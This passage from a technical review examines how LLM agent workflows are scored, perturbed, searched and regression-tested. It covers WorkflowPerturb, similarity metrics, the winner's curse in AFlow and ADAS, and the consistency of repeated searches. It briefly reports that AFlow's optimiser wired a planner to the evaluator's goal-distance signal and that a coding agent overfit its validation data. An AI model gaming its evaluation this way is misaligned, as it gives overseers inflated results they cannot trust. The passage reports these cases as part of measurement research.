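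A simple measure of outcome robustness exists. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.90. The score is capped at 1, so a lucky set of paraphrases cannot push it higher. Applying the formula to RobustFlow's clusters would show whether a generator with a similarity of 0.52 gives worse answers after a rewording than one with a similarity of 0.90.

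Because the ratio compares totals, it can miss changes on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to solve and solve ten that it used to fail, the ratio stays at 1.00 even though the results of twenty tasks have changed. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately, by running each task several times. If an agent solves a task in a fraction $p$ of the runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The same calculation over several wordings of one task would reveal these changes.

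*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) searches for workflows by evaluating them on accuracy, cost and speed, and also on how much their accuracy varies across paraphrases of a request and across repeated runs. These two kinds of variation correlate at only 0.63, so a workflow that gives steady results when rerun may still be sensitive to wording.

Lu and colleagues also address the trade-off in RobustFlow's ablation. RobustFlow combines task score and frequency into one number before training, so a user who would rather have the 5 points of accuracy back must retrain the generator. MoFlow's search keeps every workflow design that no other design beats on all five measures at once. A user can then state how much each measure matters and look up a suitable workflow without a new search. On six benchmarks, its range of trade-offs was 10.9% larger than the best rival's by a standard measure,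 even though each rival was rerun for every set of preferences.

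## Removing, merging and rewording steps: do similarity scores notice?

When a cloud service breaks, engineers often work through a troubleshooting guide. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by hand as slow and error-prone. *LLexus* (Las-Casas, Kumbhare and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a system for automating the guides, reports that they are often long, uneven in quality and full of gaps that only insiders can fill.

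LLexus, which Microsoft runs in production, compiles a guide into an incident-response workflow. A series of model-based agents selects tools, extracts the guide's structure, fills in each step and validates the result. An engineer reviews the workflow, and the approved version then runs at every matching incident, so the expensive reasoning happens once, in advance, instead of during each outage.

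A regenerated workflow can differ greatly from the approved one. Drawing on more than two years of operating LLexus, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name three routine changes in *WORKFLOWPERTURB* that often cause this: running the same request again, moving to a newer model, and rewriting an agent's prompts or orchestration code. Moving to a newer model is sometimes compulsory because providers retire old ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of several versions of Claude in which one version wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata.

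An engineer must then decide whether the new workflow is safe to ship. Nobody can read every regenerated workflow closely, so a similarity score against the approved version would help, but Kanda and colleagues found such scores hard to interpret in practice. A fall from 0.90 to 0.84 could mean that the model rephrased a few steps or that it dropped an essential one. Their benchmark, WorkflowPerturb, applies edits of known size to reference workflows and records how much each score changes.

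### How the benchmark edits a workflow

Kanda and colleagues took their 4,973 reference workflows from the training data of Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, keeping only those with at least five steps. Unlike the test set, these workflows had no human review. The median workflow has six steps and the longest has 41. WikiHow (how-to articles) and ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation) supply 86% of the workflows, so most describe everyday tasks and few resemble incident response.

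A language model edits each workflow in three ways. It deletes steps, merges them ("locate the mug" and "pick up the mug" become one step), or rewords them ("find the remote control" becomes "locate the remote control device"). It applies each kind of edit at severities of 10%, 30% and 50%, which gives 44,757 variants.

Severity means the share of steps edited, rounded up to a whole step. A six-step workflow therefore loses one, two or three steps, so the actual shares are 17%, 33% and 50%, while a five-step workflow loses 20%, 40% and 60%. Merging affects more steps than deletion at the same severity. In the example given to the model, "compress two steps" merges four steps into two, which shortens a five-step workflow to three steps.

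GPT-4o often got the number of edits wrong. Its first attempts failed the automatic checks for 17.7% of deletions, 27.5% of merges and 44.7% of rewordings. After a failure, the program sent the error back for another try, and after repeated failures it switched to other models, which left 225 variants for special handling. A later recount still found 175 variants with the wrong number of steps, but excluding them changes no average by more than 0.0022.

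These checks count steps but don't test meaning, so Kanda and colleagues also read 90 variants, ten for each kind of edit at each severity. They found that 89 were as intended. The exception was a merge that kept the instruction to print a shipping label but lost the one to send the package. One failure in 90 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and all 90 variants came from WikiHow.

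### Seven scores

Two of the scores are structural. Chain F1 is the node-chain score from the previous section. Graph F1 is Qiao and colleagues' own graph score. If the largest set of matched steps with identical arrows has $k$ members, and the candidate and reference have $|V^P|$ and $|V^G|$ steps, then

$$F_{\text{graph}}=\frac{2k}{|V^P|+|V^G|}$$

For two steps to match, Kanda and colleagues require a similarity of 0.8 instead of the original 0.6.

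BLEU and GLEU join all the step descriptions into one text and count the short word sequences it shares with the reference. BERTScore compares the descriptions by embedding instead of exact words. It matches steps by position and stops when the shorter list ends.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures order. Among $n$ matched steps, it counts the pairs that appear in the same order in both workflows ($C$) and the pairs that appear in opposite orders ($D$):

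$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

Finally, GPT-4o acts as a judge. It uses a written rubric to compare the two workflows and gives a mark from 0 to 5. Kanda and colleagues average the marks from three calls and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

To summarise how fast a score $m$ falls, they average its slope between 10% and 30% severity and its slope between 30% and 50%. The middle value cancels, leaving

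$$\Delta_m=2.5\,\big[\bar s_m(10\%)-\bar s_m(50\%)\big]$$

where $\bar s_m$ is the average score at that severity. For deletions and merges, Kanda and colleagues set target scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which correspond to a sensitivity of 1. For rewording, the target is constant, so the ideal sensitivity is 0.

### Which score responds to which edit

Each cell gives the average score at 10% and 50% severity, with the sensitivity in brackets.

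| Score | Steps deleted | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90 to 0.61 (0.72) | 0.86 to 0.45 (1.04) | 0.97 to 0.85 (0.29) |
| Chain F1 | 0.90 to 0.61 (0.72) | 0.86 to 0.44 (1.04) | 0.96 to 0.85 (0.29) |
| BLEU | 0.79 to 0.29 (1.23) | 0.87 to 0.51 (0.88) | 0.85 to 0.50 (0.88) |
| GLEU | 0.80 to 0.42 (0.96) | 0.86 to 0.53 (0.84) | 0.86 to 0.52 (0.84) |
| BERTScore | 0.81 to 0.72 (0.24) | 0.41 to 0.32 (0.23) | 0.94 to 0.79 (0.39) |
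| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.81 to 0.44 (0.94) | 0.74 to 0.17 (1.42) | 1.00 to 0.99 (0.02) |
| Judge | 0.64 to 0.32 (0.80) | 0.65 to 0.37 (0.70) | 0.98 to 0.99 (−0.03) |

The structural scores fall steadily as steps are removed, but nearly all of the drop follows arithmetically from the number of missing steps. If five of six steps remain unchanged, Chain F1 is 10/11, or 0.91, whichever step is missing. Merging steps lowers the structural scores more, probably because a merge removes one step and also changes the text of another, which may then no longer match anything.

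Graph F1 should be stricter than Chain F1. If a model deletes a middle step from a chain of six and joins the steps on either side, the new arrow has no counterpart in the reference, so Graph F1 should be at most 0.73. Yet the two scores have the same averages for deletion at every severity, so Graph F1 adds almost nothing to Chain F1 in this benchmark. Perhaps the models mostly removed steps at the ends or left the gaps open, or perhaps the scoring code is more lenient than the definition.

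The results for Kendall's $\tau$ don't fit its definition either. Deleting a step doesn't change the order of the others, so $\tau$ should stay at 1. The reported averages are 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44, close to the share of steps that remain in a five- or six-step workflow. The code apparently lowers the score for missing steps, but the printed formula doesn't, so a team that implemented the formula would get a score that deletions don't affect.

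BLEU and GLEU fall almost as fast for harmless rewording as for lost steps, so it is hard to tell the cause from a low score. Kanda and colleagues write that these scores fall more under merging than under deletion, but in their own figures the scores fall more under deletion, as one would expect when a merged step keeps most of the original words.

BERTScore is the least sensitive. For deletions, it falls from 0.81 at 10% to 0.68 at 30%, then rises to 0.72 at 50%. This happens because it compares steps by position. Deleting the first step shifts all the others, so every comparison pairs the wrong steps, while deleting the last step leaves the score perfect. At high severity, only about three steps are left to compare, and these come from the start of the workflow, where fewer deletions have shifted them. Position probably also explains the average of 0.41 for mild merging, since a single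 early merge misaligns every step after it.

The judge gives almost full marks to reworded workflows and clearly lower ones to workflows with missing steps. But its scores level off as more steps are deleted. The average falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and then only to 0.32, so the judge barely distinguishes a workflow that has lost a third of its steps from one that has lost half. Its rubric is also ambiguous, because one missing minor step can be scored 4 under one heading and 3 under another.

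### Why harmless rewording lowers a structural score

Rewording leaves every step and arrow in place, so Graph F1 should remain at 1.0. But it falls below 1.0 in 19.55% of variants at 10% severity, 42.47% at 30% and 59.18% at 50%. The lowest value is 0.27.

This happens because the program matches steps by their text. If a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.79 to the original, the program treats the step as missing. One failed match in a six-step workflow lowers the score to 0.83, and two lower it to 0.67. Most variants at 10% severity have only one reworded step, so about one paraphrase in five falls below the threshold.

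A lower threshold would match more paraphrases, but it would also match different steps that involve the same thing, such as opening a cupboard and closing it. Kanda and colleagues didn't test other thresholds. The RobustFlow experiments also match steps by embedding, so some of the structural change they report after a request is reworded may only be a change in how the generator worded its steps.

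### Alerts on individual workflows

Averages can hide what happens to a single workflow, and engineers have to judge workflows one at a time. Kanda and colleagues therefore propose alert thresholds and count how often each would fire. They recommend the structural scores for missing steps, Kendall's $\tau$ for merged steps, and BLEU or GLEU for changed descriptions.

| Alert | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 30% merged | 50% reworded |
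|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph/Chain F1 below 0.75 | 2.9% | 58.4% | 77.9% | 21.5% |
| Kendall's $\tau$ below 0.65 | 4.3% | 70.5% | 89.7% | 1.7% |
| BLEU/GLEU below 0.70 | 13.5% | 92.2% | 40.5% | 91.8% |

The structural alert misses 41.6% of the workflows that lost 30% of their steps and fires on 21.5% of the workflows with heavy but harmless rewording. Whether it catches a deletion depends largely on the workflow's length. At 30% severity, a seven-step workflow loses three steps, scores 0.73 and sets off the alert, while a six-step one loses two, scores 0.80 and passes. A five-step workflow that loses two steps scores exactly 0.75, so a rounding error could determine whether the alert fires.

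These figures also cast doubt on the recommendation for missing steps. The $\tau$ alert catches more of the 30% deletions than the structural alert and hardly ever fires on rewording. Its main drawback is that it fires on 21.0% of mild merges, compared with 15.0% for the structural alert. On this benchmark it looks like the better single alert for both kinds of damage, provided the code penalises missing steps.

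The BLEU alert catches 92.2% of the 30% deletions, but heavy rewording triggers it just as readily. It is more useful alongside $\tau$. If BLEU drops while $\tau$ stays steady, the model has probably only changed the wording. If both drop, steps have probably been removed or merged.

Kanda and colleagues suggest three ways to adjust the alerts. A team can raise the threshold if it fears outages, or lower it if it gets too many false alarms. It can require two scores, such as BLEU and BERTScore, to fall together before triggering an alert. It can also repeat the procedure on its own approved workflows and set thresholds from the results. The published rates cover only single alerts, so it's unclear how many real regressions the two-score rule would miss.

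They also advise running the cheap scores first and using the judge only for doubtful cases, since each call to GPT-4o costs about 0.5 to 1 cent and takes several seconds. The judge's results are least certain for long workflows. Its sensitivity to deletions was only 0.32 on the 22 reference workflows with 16 or more steps, but that is too few to establish a trend.

### Same severity, different harm

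The coding workflow from the start of this report has six steps (three drafts, a vote, a test and a repair), the median number in the benchmark. Deleting any one step counts as 10% severity. The scores below follow from the definitions.

| Step deleted | Consequence | Chain F1 | Graph F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | The vote has two programs to choose from instead of three | 0.91 | 0.91 | Wrong steps paired in 3 of 5 comparisons |
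| Test | Nothing checks the chosen program | 0.91 | 0.73 if an arrow joins vote and repair | Wrong steps paired in 1 of 5 |
| Repair | A program that fails its test never gets fixed | 0.91 | 0.91 | All pairs correct, so 1.00 |

Removing a draft usually does no harm, and it has no effect if the model gives the same answer each time. Without the repair step, the workflow fails on every problem where the chosen draft fails. Chain F1 and Graph F1 nevertheless give both deletions the same score, and BERTScore gives the more harmful deletion the higher score.

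Graph F1 gives a lower score when the test is missing, but only because the test sits in the middle of a chain. Only the judge could take a step's purpose into account, because its rubric distinguishes minor steps from key ones. Its scores for 10% deletions vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21 against 0.06 for Graph F1. This might be because it lowers the score more when an important step is deleted, but nobody labelled the importance of the deleted steps, so the data can't confirm this.

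The reference workflows also can't fully represent this example. In Qiao and colleagues' graphs, every step runs and there are no choices or loops, so the graphs can't express conditions such as "repair only if the test fails", which incident-response guides depend on. WorkflowPerturb also leaves out added, duplicated and reordered steps, wrong dependencies and wrong tools.

Kanda and colleagues ran none of the workflows, explaining that no shared test environment could execute such a varied collection. The benchmark therefore shows how scores respond to several edits, but does not directly test which edits break a workflow.

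### Expert opinion, settings and test runs

There is some evidence that workflows more similar to a reference tend to be better. Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, built a workflow generator at the software company ServiceNow and scored its output by tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one workflow into another. Domain experts marked 30 generated workflows from 0 to 10 for how well they met the request, and their marks correlated with the similarity scores at 0.78.

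That is a fairly strong relationship, but it leaves room for serious mistakes. The score doesn't account for broken structure, such as an "else" with no "if" before it, and 17.3% of the workflows that GPT-4o wrote for the same test set contained such an error. A validity check would catch these errors, but it doesn't measure whether a workflow does what the user asked. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a production platform where a workflow could pass every format check and still fail in this way, so the developers added a model as judge.

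Similarity scores can also miss changes to the settings inside a step. *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows* (Matejczyk and Aparício, 2026) includes these settings in its distance between workflows built with the automation tool n8n. In the paper's tests, inserting, deleting or rewiring a step changed the distance by 0.346 on average, but changing one setting changed it by only about 0.00008. The distance spreads its weight equally over 2,930 possible settings, so no single setting can contribute more than about 0.000085. A workflow that restarts the wrong server because of one altered value would therefore look practically identical to the approved version. Matejczyk and Aparício say that their distance doesn't establish that two workflows behave alike.

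Finding out whether a changed workflow still succeeds at its task requires running it. Yue and colleagues treat the quality of a workflow's graph and its success at the task as separate questions, and recommend measuring both. One run isn't enough, because results vary from run to run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a regression test that repeats each scenario and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", where "inconclusive" means that more runs are needed. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure fits a workflow whose old success rate is already known and was about 85% to 90%. If both versions have to be measured, the standard formula for a drop from 90% to 80% gives a little over 200 runs of each.

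With 50 scenarios at 100 runs each, a single check needs 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that this would cost 25,000 to 75,000 US dollars for complex agents on the most expensive models. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost 227 dollars for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. Stopping a check as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

Engineers can test an incident-response workflow by replaying past outages instead of staging real ones. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this for industrial control systems. Operators keep a set of recorded faults, replay them whenever the model changes, and accept the update only if a separate validator approves the resulting actions. The tutorial explicitly recommends relying on the validator's verdict over textual similarity. It also advises operators to stay on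 a fixed model version and log it with every decision, because a provider may change a cloud model without notice.

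## Running the same search again: chance in workflow optimisers

AFlow and ADAS keep the best-scoring of many workflows, and a second search may end with a different one. A regression test can show that the finished workflow still works, but not whether another search would find one as good. Checking that means repeating the search, which is expensive. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which introduces a method for optimising agents, ran each search only once in its main experiments because a complete search costs far more than rerunning a finished agent.

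### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search produces 20 workflows that are all equally good, each with a 0.5 chance of solving any task, and the program tests each one on 20 tasks. A workflow's measured score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{20}}\approx 0.11$$

The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors (0.21) above the true value. The search would therefore typically report a winning score of about 0.71, although that workflow solves only half of all tasks. Each measurement is accurate on average, but picking the highest one introduces an error that statisticians call selection bias or the winner's curse.

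The bias can also look like progress. In this example, the best score so far averages 0.63 after 5 candidates, 0.67 after 10 and 0.71 after 20. A chart of the best score so far never falls, so it would resemble a learning curve even though no workflow was better than the first.

Usually some candidates really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ the average height of the best of $K$ scores in standard deviations, and $h^2$ the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If the program scores the candidates on fresh tasks, the winner's measured gain is too high by an average of

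$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

With 20 equal workflows, $h^2$ is 0 and the formula gives the 0.21 above. If the workflows' true scores also had a standard deviation of 0.11, $h^2$ would be 0.5. The winner would then score about 0.30 above the average workflow, although its true score would be only 0.15 higher. Picking it would still be worthwhile, but half of its apparent advantage would disappear on new tasks.

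Accepting an edit only when it raises the score can make the bias worse. The same paper gives the example of an edit that actually lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 3 points, about 16% of such edits will appear to raise the score, by 1.6 points on average. AFlow would log these as successes and include them in the optimiser's input in later rounds.

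Real searches may be less biased than the example with 20 equal workflows. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured selection bias in AutoML, software that automatically tries many machine-learning models. The bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points at the largest budget, against a theoretical bound of 1.30. The gap is partly because the measurement compares the winner with an already well-chosen model, while the bound compares it with the average one. Similar candidates also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so chance creates smaller differences between their scores.

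Scoring each candidate five times, as AFlow and ADAS do, helps if the chance variation comes from the model's answers. With five independent runs per task, the standard error in the example would fall to 0.05 and the bias to 0.09. But if a workflow solves the same ten tasks every time, all five runs give the same score, the bias stays at 0.21, and only more tasks would reduce it. AFlow's executor ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated runs more alike.

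### ADAS and AFlow against a simple vote

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six automatic methods, including ADAS and AFlow, with a much simpler one that asks the same model to reason through a question five times and returns the most common answer. The four public benchmarks cover science questions (GPQA-Diamond), hard mathematics (HLE-Maths), software repair (SWE-Bench Lite) and research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus). The team also wrote a synthetic set of finance problems, SMFR, to suit agents working in parallel.

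The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Most results are averages of three runs. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the runs as independent but do not say whether each one repeated the search. Each cell below gives the accuracy with GPT-5 in per cent and, in brackets, the cost in US dollars, including the cost of the search.

| Benchmark | Five-sample vote | AFlow | ADAS |
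|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4 (46) | 84.1 (275) | 85.2 (832) |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1 (286) | 39.1 (998) | 27.2 (125) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9 (67) | 75.8 (190) | 67.6 (650) |
| SMFR | 57.0 (478) | 56.9 (901) | 20.2 (427) |

The vote's figure is the best of several measured scores, so it too benefits slightly from selection bias. That could account for some of the gap on GPQA-Diamond but hardly for the gap of 18 to 30 points on SWE-Bench Lite.

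The searches had very little data for choosing the best workflow. Each public benchmark set aside 32 problems for validation, and SMFR only 16, so a single problem was worth about 3 points on the public benchmarks and 6 on SMFR. At an accuracy of 85%, a score on 32 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three methods on GPQA-Diamond. Jwalapuram and colleagues also had to shorten some of the ADAS searches with GPT-5 from 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 because of cost. The poor ADAS result on SMFR comes from a search of 10 rounds.

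Jwalapuram and colleagues ran ADAS on GPQA-Diamond with several random seeds and tracked its validation accuracy. Accuracy often peaked early and then fell or levelled off, which they attribute to "lucky" iterations. Hu and colleagues had reported a different pattern on the ARC puzzles, where better agents appeared in later rounds. When Jwalapuram's team wrote to them, Hu and colleagues confirmed that they had scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest result. Jwalapuram's team suspects this explains the difference.

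Choosing designs on the test set produces the bias described above, so the published ARC scores are probably too high. An uneven curve is weaker evidence of luck, because ADAS asks for novel designs and some of them will be worse. Rerunning the designs behind the early peaks on new questions would show whether the peaks were real. The study did not do this, but it did compare design features. Designs that sample several answers and take the most consistent one averaged 82.19%, 1.34 points above the overall mean, and more specialised forms of coordination added almost nothing.

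Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected the 14 final workflows that AFlow found with three models on five datasets. Seven share a simple structure that sends one prompt three times and combines the answers. The workflows that GPT-5 produced for science questions and GPT-4o produced for finance problems are almost the same few lines of code, with a `range(3)` in each. Four of the seven scored below the five-sample vote, perhaps partly because they take three samples instead of five.

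The experiment's design made this result more likely, because AFlow could use only three operators on every dataset: a plain model call, a call with step-by-step reasoning, and the operator that combines answers. It lacked the test-running operator that the MBPP workflow at the start of this report depends on. Still, the result fits Xu and colleagues' guess that AFlow sometimes falls back on a generic workflow. A search can find workflows with much the same structure on each run and still do no better than a method that needs no search.

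### Systems that beat the vote

The automatic methods did better on HLE-Maths with the two strongest models. With GPT-5, the vote solved 33.9% of the problems, MAS-Zero 38.2% and MAS-Orchestra 37.6%. MAS-Zero, which designs several teams of agents for each question and then picks an answer, cost eleven times as much as the vote. MAS-Orchestra, which uses a trained model to assign each question to agents, cost only about a quarter more.

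With Gemini-2.5-Pro, the vote solved 26.2% of the problems, and several automatic methods beat it. DyLAN, which selects the most useful agents during a discussion, solved 32.1%. Its lead is 10 problems out of 168 in a single run, so the run needs repeating. AFlow scored below the vote with both models.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a workflow for SMFR by hand. Each SMFR problem involves using several investors' transactions and a month of share prices to work out who could have reached a profit target first or last. In the expert workflow, one agent turns the question into structured data. A Python program then handles all investors in parallel, using one agent to find the relevant prices and another to do the arithmetic. Ordinary code compares the dates and selects the correct investor.

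With GPT-5, this workflow solved 96.5% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for the vote, at a similar cost. It also raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes. The automatic methods produced only three statistically significant gains of 4.3 to 6.6 points on SMFR, and these cost 1.9 to 5 times as much as the vote.

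The expert workflow had an advantage because its designers also wrote the problems and knew which steps would solve them. But it shows that a workflow could beat the vote by nearly 40 points. A difference of that size would stand out even on 16 validation problems, where the standard error is about 12 points. ADAS can write any Python program, so it failed here mainly because it did not propose a good design, and more careful scoring would not have helped.

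### Three complete searches on ALFWorld

The most direct evidence on repeated searches comes from *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Its optimiser rewrites an agent's harness, which is the code around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and control flow. After each round, a diagnostic agent examines the execution traces and reports recurring failures. The program records each failure's evidence, status and attempted repairs. The optimiser then picks a few failures to work on and an earlier version to start from, and changes at most three components.

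ADIAS and four rival methods were each run three times from start to finish on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks that also appear in WorkflowPerturb. Each search lasted ten rounds and chose its final agent using just 15 validation tasks. Each method's three final agents then attempted the same 134 test tasks.

Two measures compare the agents task by task. Let $y_i^{(j)}$ be 1 if the agent from search $j$ solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails. With $N$ tasks,

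$$\text{Pass@3}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\prod_{j=1}^{3}\big(1-y_i^{(j)}\big)\Big),\qquad \text{Pass}^3=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{3}y_i^{(j)}$$

Pass@3 is the share of tasks that at least one of three agents solves, and Pass^3 is the share that all three solve. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of tasks where success depends on which agent attempts them.

| Method | Mean score and standard deviation | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Solved by some agents only |
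|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADIAS | 93.3 ± 1.3 | 98.5 | 86.6 | 11.9 |
| AHE | 81.1 ± 2.4 | 88.8 | 68.7 | 20.1 |
| DGM-H | 71.6 ± 3.3 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 54.7 ± 19.2 | 89.6 | 23.1 | 66.5 |

The fifth method, SkillOpt, edits only a text document of advice and solved no tasks in any search.

Meta-Harness can edit the entire harness, and its results varied so much between searches that a developer who ran it once might have got a fairly good agent or a very poor one. Its average is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 11 points, so ADIAS's 12-point lead over AHE is better established than its 39-point lead over Meta-Harness.

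DGM-H's mean score on ALFWorld hardly changed between searches, even though the three resulting agents disagreed on 47% of the tasks. Some of that disagreement would occur without a new search. In a separate experiment on customer-service tasks, Jiang and colleagues ran one fixed DGM-H agent twice, and it succeeded once and failed once on 9 of 32 tasks. Running each of the three ALFWorld agents several times would separate the variation between runs from the variation between searches.

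Meta-Harness behaved differently in *AutoSaddler*, where two independent searches on GAIA2, a benchmark for assistant agents, produced agents that scored 51.5% and 51.2%. The hand-written baseline agent also scored 51.5%, so the two scores may be close only because neither search found an improvement. AutoSaddler's own method scored 60.7% and 58.6%, a more useful kind of consistency because both scores are above the baseline.

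It is unclear which part of ADIAS makes its searches so consistent. When Jiang and colleagues kept the failure records but always continued from the best-scoring agent, the ALFWorld result fell from 94.0% to 75.4%. Always continuing from the latest agent gave 41.0%. Inheriting a bad edit could plausibly cause either drop, but each variant has only one published score, and searches can differ so much that part of either drop could be chance.

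### Scoring each candidate once

Repeated scoring is much less practical when every test runs in a simulator. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted ADAS and AFlow to agents that navigate buildings, answer questions about what they see, or control a robot arm. They also tested their own search method, KDLoop. For the navigation agent MapGPT, one AFlow search took 4,536 episodes and almost 12 hours of simulation. Scoring every candidate five times would have taken 22,680 episodes.

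They therefore scored each candidate once, which broke AFlow's stopping rule. The rule checks whether the average score of the top three workflows has changed by more than a set number of standard errors. Variance can't be estimated from a single score, so the program recorded it as zero for every workflow. The search could then count as settled only if the average stayed exactly the same, whatever number of standard errors the user had chosen, and even a lucky gain of one episode would count as progress.

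The noise also affected the choice of parents. Zhou and colleagues used the settings in AFlow's released code, with $\alpha$ at 0.2, $\lambda$ at 0.3 and scores on a scale of 0 to 100. When they reran one of AFlow's designs for SmartWay, another navigation agent, it succeeded in 43%, 32% and 41% of the same 100 episodes. In the part of the formula that favours high scores, a workflow with 43% gets nine times the weight of one with 32%. An unlucky first test could therefore have led the search to rarely select a design that it would otherwise have kept developing.

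In that design, AFlow's optimiser had also connected the planner to the evaluator's measurement of the distance to the goal, which a real robot would not have. Zhou and colleagues excluded the design from later tests.

The design that ADAS found for SmartWay suited the particular episodes used in the search, but rerunning it on those episodes didn't reveal this. It scored 36.0% during the search. Three reruns removed some of the luck in execution and averaged 33.7%, still 4 points better than the original agent. On 100 new episodes, it succeeded in only 18.7%, compared with 27.7% for the original agent, a loss of 9 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 15 points). Most of this loss came from a step that takes a vote among three samples. When Zhou and colleagues added only that step to the original agent, success fell by 7 points.

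Some gains did hold up, with all three search methods improving MapGPT by 5.1 to 6.6 points on new episodes. AFlow and KDLoop independently found an edit that makes the agent tolerate small errors in elevation. AFlow's version added 5.2 points by itself.

Finding the same edit repeatedly doesn't show that it works, though. Zhou and colleagues ran three of the searches two more times in fresh sessions, and more than 75% of the edits recurred, in a different order. For ADAS on SmartWay, the combination that produced the 9-point loss, 18 of 20 recurred. The published comparison covers the edits but not the scores, so it doesn't show whether the repeated searches ended with equally poor agents.

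### Flipping the optimiser's decisions

A noisy score does harm when it leads the search to keep a bad workflow or discard a good one. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) tested this by deliberately introducing wrong decisions. Its method, LAWA, makes workflows faster by removing agents or letting them run in parallel. A small neural network predicts each edited workflow's accuracy. LAWA rejects those predicted to be less accurate than the original and keeps the fastest of the rest.

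In the test, the program reversed each keep-or-reject decision with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows the accuracy of the final workflows in per cent. The last column comes from the paper's main comparison and gives the accuracy of randomly connected agents.

| Benchmark | No reversals | 0.1 | 0.2 | Random workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 92.9 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 63.9 |
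| AQuA | 83.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| MATH500 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.9 | 66.5 |

The losses are small, at most 1.2 points. But on HumanEval and MATH500, a random workflow does almost as well as an optimised one, so bad decisions can lower the score only slightly. With a reversal rate of 0.2, LAWA's small advantage on these two benchmarks disappears. MBPP and AQuA are more informative because the optimised workflows started 2 to 3 points ahead of the random ones there. They kept about three-quarters of that lead.

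LAWA's search can tolerate such errors because it ends with a bad workflow only if it wrongly keeps one and also wrongly rejects every good workflow that is faster. If $m$ good workflows are faster than all the bad ones, and each decision flips independently with probability $\alpha$, the chance of wrongly rejecting all of them is $\alpha^m$. With $\alpha=0.2$, that is 20% for one such workflow and 0.8% for three, but there is no such protection when $m=0$.

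Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A network that overrates workflows without a checking step will overrate many of them, and these workflows also run faster because they skip the check. LAWA would therefore tend to select them. So the test is evidence that LAWA tolerates occasional random errors, which are a milder problem than an evaluator that is consistently wrong about one kind of design.

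### Which repeats are worth paying for

Because a search can still succeed after some wrong decisions, it makes sense to reserve extra tests for the leading candidates. The example with 20 equal workflows used 400 test runs. Retesting the top three on 100 new tasks each would add 300 runs and reduce the standard error of each score to 0.05. The best of the three new scores would then be only about 0.04 too high on average, instead of 0.21. A final test of the chosen workflow on another set of new tasks would remove the bias from the reported score.

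Those tasks must stay out of the search. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It developed 34 methods using results from six models and saw the validation error after each attempt, which fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The validation procedure held out one of the six models at a time, but the agent repeatedly used the same six models' results to revise its methods, so those results were no longer new data.

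None of this measures how much one search differs from the next. That requires repeating the whole search and reporting the spread, as Jiang and colleagues did. Three searches are a minimum. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three values runs from about half to six times the measured one, so the true value behind ADIAS's 1.3 points could be as high as 8. More repeats can be affordable for text tasks. An outside team paid 44 dollars for one AFlow search, so five would cost 220. Researchers should then report all five results, because publishing only the best would bring back the selection bias.

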